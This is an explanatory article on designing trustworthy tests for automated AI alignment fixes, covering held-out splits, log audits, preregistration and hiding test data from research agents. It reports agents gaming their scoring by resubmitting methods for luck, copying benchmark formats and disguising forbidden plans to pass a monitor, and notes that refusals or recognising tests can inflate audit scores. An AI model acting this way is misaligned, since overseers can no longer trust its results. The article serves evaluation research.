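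To find out how the improvement itself varies, the developer has to retrain the model with different categories left out, because the fixed model has already trained on most of the other categories. Leaving out each of the 55 in turn takes 55 training runs with fixed settings, or 1,650 if she repeats A3's 30 rounds of tuning each time. Dividing the categories into 11 groups of five and leaving out one group at a time reduces this to 11 runs, or 330 with tuning, which is practical for a small model with LoRA. She would also learn which categories the fix doesn't generalise to, which she can't learn from a single split for the categories she trained on.

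With fixed settings, the estimate will be slightly too good, because the original run used the left-out categories to choose those settings. The larger problem is that leaving out a single category makes the test easy, because its close relatives usually stay in the training data. Leaving out a whole branch of A3's family tree of categories would be a harder test, but somebody would have to decide where a branch begins.

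The m-value also depends on which analyses count as defensible and how often each one appears in the comparison. About 20% of the human results on immigration came from types of statistical model that the agents never used. But when Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison with a model from another company, 93% of the results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

Resampling also can't add cases that the generator never made. If none of the 55 categories has a user who pleads or flatters, none of the 29 million tests does either. All of them share the generator's style and the judge's mistakes. The improvement could be close to 54 points on every possible split and still be only 20 points on a test somebody else wrote. A narrow range of results therefore shows only that the choice of split made little difference, not that the fix will work for real users.

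### Auditing the logs

Another way to expose the choices is to publish the complete record of what the agent did. To measure how much this helps, Luo and colleagues collected 200 research projects for each of four flaws: a poor choice of benchmark, leaked test data, misuse of metrics, and reporting only the best test scores. Half the projects in each set had that set's flaw. The researchers then used a language model to try to identify the flawed projects, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

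| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting the best test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the papers by themselves were almost useless for this purpose, partly because written reports leave a lot out. When Balaji and colleagues compared reports with code in the red-card study, they found only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code in the matching reports, and about 53% of those in the human teams' code.

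The audit with logs caught 78% of the flawed projects but still flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had a flaw, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have one. For the choice of benchmark, the closest to a choice of split, it wrongly flagged 42% of the sound projects. The results for leaked data and metrics may be too optimistic, because Luo and colleagues had to plant some of these flaws by hand, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. The auditor was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

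Auditors who work from a checklist will miss choices that aren't on it. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu extracted 1,120 decisions from agents' work on the red-card question, and a third of them didn't fit any of the 21 kinds on their list.

A log also records only what the agent did with the results it saw, while Gelman and Loken's argument is about what it would have done with different results. If a splitting agent says it set aside "the most complicated categories", an auditor can use the log to check whether it had seen the failure rates, but not whether they influenced its choice. This question can't be settled for a human researcher, because nobody can erase her memory and show her different data.

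With an agent, a developer could test whether failure rates influence how it splits the data. The developer could give the agent the same categories many times, randomly reassigning the failure rates among them each time, much as Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores. If the agent tends to pick whichever categories are shown with high rates, its choices depend on the rates. Each repetition takes little more than one request to a language model. Hiding the rates from the agent would be simpler still, though the agent could then recognize hard categories from their descriptions.

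## Fixing the test in advance: preregistration

A developer can also remove the freedom to choose through *preregistration*, which means making a dated, unchangeable record of the test and its analysis before anyone can see the results. Medical journals have required it for about twenty years, and psychologists adopted it in the 2010s, so there is plenty of evidence on how well it works for human researchers.

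### What a registration commits

A researcher files her plan with a registry, an outside website that stamps it with the date and keeps the original version. The plan states the hypothesis, the number of participants, which data she will leave out, the statistical analysis, and the *primary outcome*, the measurement she will use to judge whether the treatment worked. The main registry for medical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Five years later, an international committee of medical editors began requiring that trials be registered before they started to be considered for publication.

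Preregistration makes the researcher's choices (φ in Gelman and Loken's notation) independent of the data (y). She can still run other analyses afterwards if she labels them exploratory.

Preregistration only works if readers can find the plan and it contains enough detail. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 38 plans behind articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They had to set 11 aside, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked something basic, such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

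In a *Registered Report*, the researcher sends her plan to a journal before she collects any data, so reviewers can object to the design while she can still change it. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the study however it turns out. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that she can then make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. It addresses two problems with ordinary registration, where nobody else has checked whether the test is any good and a journal can still reject a disappointing result.

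### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence for registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

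Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to pick the primary outcome at the end, about half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

The share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo, rather than with an effective drug, barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so the choice of comparison is unlikely to explain the drop. Two other changes could also explain it, though. Ordinary care for heart patients has improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a larger part in designing the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin can't separate these changes from registration, because they all happened at around the same time, and they don't claim that registration caused the drop.

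Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 trials had started before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if it was on the site before its results were published. The investigators in those 18 may well have chosen the primary outcome in an earlier protocol, but the registry can't prove it.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids some of these problems. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* makes this comparison across 169 acupuncture trials that named a primary outcome. The result was significant in 53% of the registered trials and 56% of the unregistered ones, a difference well within chance. Trials registered before they began were no less likely than the rest to report a significant result (58% against 51%).

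### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration

The differences are much larger for Registered Reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary articles and also found less support for hypotheses in the Registered Reports.

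Parapsychology is a useful test case for preregistration because, if telepathy and the like don't exist, about 5% of its statistical tests should come out significant by chance. Wiseman and Watt (2026) point out in *Study preregistration* that the field had a prototype of Registered Reports long before mainstream psychology did. According to *Registered reports*, 8.4% of the tests in these early papers were significant, which is compatible with chance, compared with 28.4% in ordinary papers.

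These comparisons can't separate the effect of a fixed plan from the effect of guaranteed publication. A journal that accepts a study in advance will print negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) left Registered Reports out of *Preregistration in practice* to isolate the effect of the plan itself. They paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others from the same years that cited much of the same literature. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. However, the preregistered studies had larger samples, which made them more likely to detect real effects, so preregistration may have prevented some false positives while the larger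 samples added true ones.

A newer comparison found a small difference. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, reviewed 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Among studies with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5% of those that were preregistered and 56.7% of those that weren't. A likely reason the difference wasn't larger is that 93 of the 134 preregistered articles with a hypothesis had registered a different one or none at all.

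### Plans that researchers don't follow

Medicine has the same problem, even in its leading journals. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared all 67 trials that five of these journals published during six weeks in 2015 with their original plans. All five journals endorsed a guideline that allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the change. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

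Goldacre and colleagues wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

Across a much larger literature, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) puts the share of studies with a discrepancy in a primary outcome at 29% to 37%. This includes some disclosed changes, because many of the underlying surveys didn't separate them from undisclosed ones. Claesen and colleagues did, and found that of the 27 psychology studies whose plans were clear enough to check, two followed the plan, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose.

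Deviating from a plan isn't misconduct. One team in that sample recruited 81 children instead of 80 by mistake, and said so. Sometimes the data violate the assumptions of the planned analysis, and a researcher who sticks to it will get a worse answer than one who changes it. This is also why some methodologists doubt that preregistration in itself improves inference, since registering a bad plan doesn't make it better. The psychologists behind the Beatles experiment favour preregistration, but the title of their 2021 article describes it as "neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science".

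On the whole, the evidence suggests that a plan does little if nobody reviews it or compares it with the finished study. The strongest results come from a format in which somebody does both.

### When the answer is already available

Investigators in a heart trial can't know the result when they register, because the heart attacks they will count haven't happened yet. The developer of a fixing pipeline can, because the target model already exists, a language model can write the test cases on demand, and in the August study each version took about half an hour to train on one GPU. She could try twenty splits one day, register the one with the best result the next, and then follow the plan exactly. The timestamp on the plan wouldn't show that she had already seen the result when she filed it.

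Late registration happens in medicine too. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports 63 late registrations among 312 registered trials in gastroenterology and hepatology. Anyone can detect a late registration by comparing a trial's registration date with its start date, but a private training run leaves no public date to compare.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, make the same point about research that uses language models to label data. Once a company has released a model, a researcher can run it as often as she likes, so an ordinary registration offers no protection. (*P-hacking* means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.)

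### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops her procedure on current models, then registers it in full, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after the registration. She can't have tuned her prompts to that model, because nobody outside the company could run it when she registered.

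To test this, they set two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find:

- In the review task, a model had to judge whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero.
- In the diet task, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, and the second day was lower about half the time.

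They then tried 11 configurations, some neutral and some slanted. One prompt for the diet task, for example, described the second day as a follow-up when healthier choices were likely. Other configurations changed the model's randomness or gave it ten items at once. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

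| | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Review task | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Diet task | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

These figures cover 20 models from four companies, most of them released before the experiment. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

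Thomas and colleagues publish the results for every model and configuration, which help to interpret the 73%. In the diet task, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) reached the threshold overall. Among configurations that had worked on the previous model, 27% worked again. So choosing a configuration because it had succeeded on the last model gave almost no advantage on the next one, which is what a registration should achieve. In the review task, 12% reached the threshold overall and 26% of those that had just worked did so again, so part of the manipulation did carry over.

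The 53% threshold in the diet task was also very low. With 100 pairs, that score is well within the range expected by chance, and an ordinary significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, so the experiment provides little evidence about manipulations strong enough to pass a conventional test.

Thomas and colleagues looked at several ways around the protocol. A researcher could register the configuration that scored highest on the latest model, or the one that has worked most often so far, but at least 60% of such choices failed on the next model. Within a single company's models, at least 50% failed, though these samples are small. She could also file many registrations privately and reveal only the one that worked. This is harder to do because AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every registration public.

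Using a newer model without registering first doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. Four of the six models released after March 25 could still be manipulated with at least one of the 11 configurations, and one is enough for a researcher who is free to search through them.

The protocol loses little sensitivity and adds little delay. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create real differences of known size, the next model detected them about as often as the same model did on a second measurement. Over the ten months they studied, the median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days.

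### A fix made for one particular model

Thomas and colleagues treat the language model as a measuring instrument, which a researcher can swap for another. In a fixing pipeline, the target model is itself what is being studied. A developer who has retrained Qwen-2.5-7B to stop giving in to users wants to know whether that model still gives in, and she can't find out by testing the next Qwen model.

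She could register the recipe instead of the fixed model: how to generate the data, train, and choose a version. She would then apply it to the next eligible model and report the result. This is a good test of a claim such as "our pipeline cures sycophancy". But a recipe can work on one model and fail on another, as A3 did on Llama, so the result wouldn't guarantee that either model in particular is fixed. The next model may also not have the failure, so the registration would need a minimum failure rate before training and a rule for moving on to a later model if the next one falls below it.

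If the claim is about one model, the test conversations must not exist yet when the developer registers her plan. She could register the instructions for writing them and have the next eligible language model generate them. GPT-5 and Grok 4 wrote noticeably different political scenarios from the same instructions, so a new generator would probably add some variety, though the conversations would still reflect her idea of what triggers the failure. Or she could commit to testing on conversations that real users have after registration. She can't have seen these in advance, and they don't contain the patterns typical of a generator, but she may have to collect many to find enough cases in which a user pushes back on a correct answer.

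Thomas and colleagues tested their protocol only on classification prompts, so the 73% doesn't apply to any of these variants. A shallow fix might carry over to new test conversations far more easily than a slanted prompt does to a new model.

### Method papers without results

Anthropic's August study applies partial preregistration to an automated pipeline. Before an agent trains a model, it has to write a short paper, without results, that covers the motivation, at least five earlier works, the training objective, the data and how the agent will construct them, and the training settings. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the agent plans to train a model on pairs of replies to a user's challenge, one that keeps the original answer and one that gives in, and states the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The system freezes the paper before any score exists and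 later posts it unchanged beside the result, so the agent can't invent a new rationale for a method that happened to work.

The system also enforces the plan, which journals rarely manage. A second language model compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ in any material way, or if the paper leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the run. The evaluator scores only the exact code that was approved. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours to check a single trial by hand after publication, whereas a pipeline can check every method before its result comes in.

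The frozen papers fix the method but leave most choices about the test open. People chose the benchmarks outside this procedure. The papers don't limit the number of attempts. The best score for a failure is the highest of roughly 150, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes it too high. The papers also don't stop an agent from rerunning the same method to get a luckier score, as some agents did. Because an agent writes each paper after seeing how earlier methods scored, the papers register single attempts, not the whole search.

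This is still better in one respect than a researcher privately filing 150 plans and revealing one. The leaderboard keeps every scored method, so a reader can see how many attempts the winner had to beat.

### What a registration of a test would contain

A registration for a fixing pipeline would have to cover the test as thoroughly as the frozen papers cover the method. Thomas and colleagues offer a template for studies that use language models as instruments, much of which can be adapted. They want the rule for eligible models to be precise enough that a third party could apply it to any new release, and the same standard suits the rest of the plan. The entries below are for an imaginary sycophancy fix.

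| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Results already seen | The untrained model's failure rate in all 55 query categories; no scores from any trained version |
| Distance claimed | New topics and new kinds of pressure, but the same chat format and the same generator |
| Sampling rule | Sort the categories into 11 groups by kind of pressure; hold out three groups, drawn with a random number that a public lottery will publish next week |
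| Judge | A named version of a model from a different company than the one whose model wrote the training replies, with its full instructions |
| Metric | Safety failure rate and false positive rate, each before and after the fix, averaged over categories |
| Number of attempts | 30 versions, compared on the validation set; one version scored on the held-out test, once |
| Failure threshold | The fix has failed if the safety failure rate drops by less than 20 points or the false positive rate rises by more than 5 |
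| Deviations | Repeat an unreadable answer once, then count it as a failure; report any other change beside the result under the original plan |

Registering the claimed distance limits what the developer can say later. If she registers "new kinds of pressure, same chat format", she can't present a good score as evidence about agents that work with files. Registration also gives critics a specific claim to dispute. For instance, they could point out that two of her groups are nearly the same.

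Drawing the test with a future random number partly solves the problem of easy trial runs, because a developer who has secretly tried twenty splits can't know which one will be drawn. But she can still shape the pool. If she has removed the categories on which her fix does badly, every possible draw will make the fix look better than it is.

The rule for unreadable answers can change the result. Thomas and colleagues retry such an answer once and then exclude it, which is reasonable when the model is only a measuring instrument. When testing a fix, the same rule would reward a model that produces gibberish under pressure.

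The list of results already seen is the hardest entry to verify. Readers can check the other entries by comparing the plan with the logs of the registered run. But those logs don't include runs the developer made elsewhere before she registered, so readers have to trust her account of what she had seen, unless someone has kept her from accessing the test.

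## Hiding the test from the agent inside one laboratory

*Isolation* is a technical separation that keeps the agent from reading the test data, whereas registering a test doesn't stop anyone from looking at it. In April 2026, after its agents had exploited their test in ways nobody foresaw, Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from ideas to the design of evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. Its August study, on fixes for ten alignment failures, used a much more careful design.

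### Who chose what

People made nearly all the choices about the test. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimize and one to hide from them. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that its labels were correct and that it provoked the behaviour. They also picked the target models, small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, they chose the usable model with the most room to improve. This may slightly exaggerate the later improvement, because some of the low scores will have been due to bad luck.

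Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 chose the fixes for each failure, working in parallel for up to 48 hours and starting from a literature survey that four other agents had written. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. The agent then started a fresh session with a file of notes on what it had already tried. The agents could copy and extend each other's code but could not train the target model on answers from a larger model, including answers they wrote themselves. Most methods used the target model's own answers, together with templates and public datasets.

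The agents' briefing named the optimized benchmarks and gave the untrained model's score on each, but contained no test examples. According to the paper's main text, the briefing never mentioned the hidden benchmark, but according to the template in the appendix, it told the agents that one existed without identifying it.

### A separate account for the test

Chen and colleagues stored the hidden data under a user account that only the evaluator, a scoring program, could read, and ran the agents' processes under a different account. When an agent submitted a trained model, the evaluator ran it and reported an overall score, the improvement on each optimized benchmark, and whether the model had kept its general abilities. The agents never received the score on the hidden benchmark.

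Requiring agents to submit a whole model also made it harder for them to work out test labels from the scores, as some had done in April. An agent can't easily change a model's answer to one question without changing its other answers.

File permissions protect only the evaluator's copy of the data, though. Most of the benchmarks are public, so the agents could have found test examples by searching the web. A rule against using benchmark data was supposed to prevent this, and a monitor enforced it by reading the agents' code before each training run. The monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have had the same blind spots.

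An agent might also guess which benchmark is hidden. The hidden test for jailbreaks was StrongREJECT, which is well known, and the literature survey covered the standard benchmarks for each failure. An agent that guessed correctly still couldn't see its score, which would limit the harm, but it could write training data in the same format.

### One score from several benchmarks

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the headroom closed:

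headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the headroom. The agents optimized the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A model that fails to improve on even one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

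Suppose one fix closes 60% of the headroom on each of three benchmarks, and another closes 98%, 80% and 2%. Both have an ordinary average of 60%, but the geometric mean is 60% for the first fix and 25% for the second. With a geometric mean, an agent therefore can't make up for a benchmark it has barely improved by doing very well on the rest.

On sycophancy, the best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on a benchmark of feedback on users' texts and 33.3% on one about personal dilemmas. Its overall score was only 26.4%, so it must have closed about 8% on the third benchmark, where the user hints at an answer before the model gives its own. This benchmark is the closest of the three to the study's definition of sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's stated belief. The fix mostly changed how the model comments on essays and dilemmas, and an ordinary average of 36% would have partly hidden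 this.

### Results on the hidden benchmarks

The table gives the best overall score on the optimized benchmarks and describes the hidden test for each failure.

| Failure | Headroom closed on the optimized benchmarks | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Text adventures that reward unethical choices |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
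| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that works with tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A different family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another section of an optimized benchmark |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from an optimized benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
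| Sycophancy | 26% | Questions with false premises, over several turns |

The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods had no effect there, the chance of ten improvements out of ten would be about one in a thousand. Nobody had used the hidden scores to choose these methods, so this is good evidence that the fixes carry over to some extent.

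Chen and colleagues also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and results on the hidden benchmarks still improved.

The comparison with human researchers is less informative. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the headroom on average across several runs, while ideas from experienced safety researchers closed 20%. But these scores come from the optimized benchmarks. The agents made over 150 attempts per run on those benchmarks, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. Comparing both groups on the hidden benchmarks would have been fairer.

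### How independent the hidden benchmarks were

Outside research groups with no stake in these fixes wrote most of the hidden benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues, who did have a stake, chose which benchmarks to use and which of those to hide.

For power seeking and privacy, the hidden cases came from the same benchmarks that the agents were optimizing, the MACHIAVELLI text adventures and PrivaCI-Bench respectively. This split resembles A3's, except that people made it, along a boundary that already existed in the data. A model that has learned MACHIAVELLI's format or scoring patterns can use that knowledge in the hidden games too.

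All ten hidden benchmarks also had to involve the same mechanism as the optimized ones. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms of deception, and they tested only the first. This is reasonable, since a fix for one may not help with the other. But it means that a good hidden score on "deception" doesn't cover everything a reader might understand by the word, and that the developers decided which behaviors counted as the same mechanism.

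A single hidden benchmark can also miss a serious problem. One team optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method failed on two others. But the same method closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection. A developer who used only InjecAgent as a hidden test would have concluded that the fix generalized well.

Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to select the method for the later tests. For each failure, they took the leading methods (the top three, according to the appendix), chose the one with the highest hidden score, and tried it on larger models and in separate audits. They acknowledge that the hidden benchmark is a validation set for this choice. Selecting the highest score tends to overstate how good the winner is, but the bias should be small with only three candidates. If all three were equally good and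 the benchmark had 200 questions, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high on average. The tests on larger models used the same hidden questions, so a method that happened to suit those questions could have kept a little of its advantage.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research may produce convincing results with critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. In an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner replied that this danger was smaller in their study because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans had chosen the benchmarks.

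### Audits by a language model

The final test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the target model. A judge then scores the conversation. For each failure, Chen and colleagues instructed the auditor to invent scenarios rather than reuse a known template. The judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. They ran audits with one, three and five turns, and the fixed models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and audit length. Larger models with the same fixes also did at least as well as their untrained versions.

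Petri was a better test than the hidden benchmark in these experiments because nobody had chosen a method by its Petri score. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, which was a weakness. If Sonnet 4.6 doesn't recognize some form of deception, it probably won't invent scenarios that provoke it, and it won't mark a model down for it. A different judge would help with the scoring but not with the scenarios. The ban on training with answers from larger models made the judge less likely to favour a fixed model for sounding like Claude.

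For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard, with 100 three-turn audits per method:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method was about as good as the winner in both cases, and for deception the difference was well within the margin of error. A method at the bottom of the leaderboard had slightly improved all the deception benchmarks but made the model more deceptive in the audits.

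Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the flattening. The optimized benchmarks may provide no more useful information once a method does reasonably well on them. Small models may be unable to become much safer with half an hour of training. Or the audit scores may still be improving steadily, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. Selection could also contribute, because some methods reach the top of a leaderboard through luck or because they suit its particular benchmarks, and neither advantage would carry over to an audit.

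The audits also provide a rough check on the benchmark results. The winning deception method closed 82% of the headroom on the optimized benchmarks, but in the audits it moved the score from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the distance to a perfect 1. The winning prompt injection method closed 79% of the headroom on the benchmarks and 86% of the distance in the audits. The scales are different, and the audit judge is strict because it scores the worst moment of a conversation, so the 54-point gap for deception doesn't show exactly how much the benchmarks overstated the improvement. But the same strict scoring produced no such shortfall for prompt injection. A reader who knew only the benchmark scores would have expected the two fixes to work about equally well.

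### What the capability checks could miss

To check that a fix hadn't damaged the model, the evaluator also ran 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

This rule is lenient because, as Chen and colleagues calculate, a drop has to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the two intervals separate. They write that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged. Scores on IFEval fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. On GSM8K, the reward-hacking fix lowered the score by 10 points.

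Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. If the intervals separate only at a gap of 11 to 13 points, an ordinary test of the difference would find a drop of about 8 to 9 points significant. By that standard, all five of the larger IFEval drops were significant. All ten scores fell, which also suggests a real decline, although some runs shared an untrained model and so aren't fully independent. Chen and colleagues first described general capability as preserved in their abstract, then revised this to "largely" preserved.

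### Looking for cheating

After the runs, Chen and colleagues scanned the complete records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 read each record in chunks and rated every chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. A single chunk with a rating of 4 or more was enough to flag the whole record, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed it in full. The scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), some of which fell into more than one category:

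| Type of cheating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Submitting an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Writing training data that copies a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Disguising a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it | 8 |

One agent described its repeated submissions as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Of the flagged methods, only a lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

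Hiding the test data doesn't stop an agent from re-running a method to benefit from a noisy score, because it doesn't need to see the questions to do that. Limiting each method to one score would prevent exact repeats, but the agent could get nearly the same effect by submitting slight variations, which the rules allow.

The 2.4% is a minimum. The scan can detect cheating only when agents reveal their intentions in their reasoning or actions, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the scan caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not hold for future models. To estimate how much the scan missed, someone could plant known cases of cheating in the records and count how many it finds.

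### When the audit becomes the target

In a last experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 fix a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one, with about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

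Both figures come from Petri, and this time the agent was also optimizing for the Petri score, so the 65% is a validation score. It comes from the best of more than 50 attempts, so it is probably partly luck. The agent also had 60 hours to learn which questions this auditor tends to generate and which answers this judge tends to score well. An auditor that improvises its questions makes the test hard to memorize, but its tendencies stay much the same from one audit to the next.

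The seven-point gap to the released model is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's training had to prepare Opus 4.8 for far more than these ten failures, while Sonnet 5 chose its solution using this one audit. The gap would probably be wider on a test that neither side had optimized for. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to overall alignment.

In two longer runs with Petri as the target, twelve agents per open model spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues expected that a model could get a better audit score by refusing more requests, recognizing that it was in a test, or writing harmless gibberish. They therefore added a check for each and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse in any of the ten areas.

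| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score that passed every check | 21.6% | 38.7% |
| Best score without the checks | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Rejected methods | 73 | 90 |
| Of these, rejected at least partly for needless refusals | 69 | 84 |

Without the check on refusals, the agents would have reported a score more than twice as high on GLM-4-32B, for a model that needlessly refused users' requests. A method failed only if its refusal score exceeded a limit based on the untrained model by more than the allowance for measurement error. Both winning methods had average scores slightly above the limit (1.047 against 1.024, and 1.015 against 1.005) and passed because of this allowance. Agents that try hundreds of methods will tend to end up with one that scores at a check's limit or slightly above it.

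The production experiment also had checks for refusals and for recognizing tests. Such checks work only for the shortcuts their designers think of, while a hidden test can catch some of the others. The public benchmarks could have served as the held-out test once Petri became the target, although many may be too easy for a model like Opus 4.8. Isolation restricts what the agents can read, but the developers still decide what the agents optimize and therefore which test is held out.

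## Giving the test to an outside keeper

Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from their agents, but they had picked it themselves and had a stake in how the fixes turned out. To avoid this conflict of interest, a developer can give the test to a *test custodian*, a person or body that holds the test, controls its use and has no stake in the score. How much this helps depends on what the developer hands over.

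### Three powers over a test

A custodian can keep the test items secret, run the scoring, and choose what to test. Many custodians have only one or two of these powers, and the developer keeps the rest.

| Power | What a developer can do if she keeps it |
|---|---|
| Keeping the items secret | Train on the test conversations, or on close copies of them |
| Running the scoring | Score many versions and report the best, or pick a lenient judge |
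| Choosing what to test | Pick the kinds of conversation that the fix handles well |

Suppose the developer of the sycophancy fix writes her test conversations with the same generator as her training data and deposits them with a university before training starts. The university keeps them private, runs the final version on them once and publishes the score. Nobody has trained on these conversations or scored 30 versions on them, but they contain the same kinds of pressure as the training data, so the overstatement in the invented example from the beginning would still be 34 points. The university's name may also make readers trust the score more than they should.

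### Protein structures that nobody has published

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures they are determining by experiment but have not yet published. The organizers release only each protein's sequence, research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the assessors do this blind, with standardized measures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough on this test, so nobody could attribute its success to a convenient choice of proteins.

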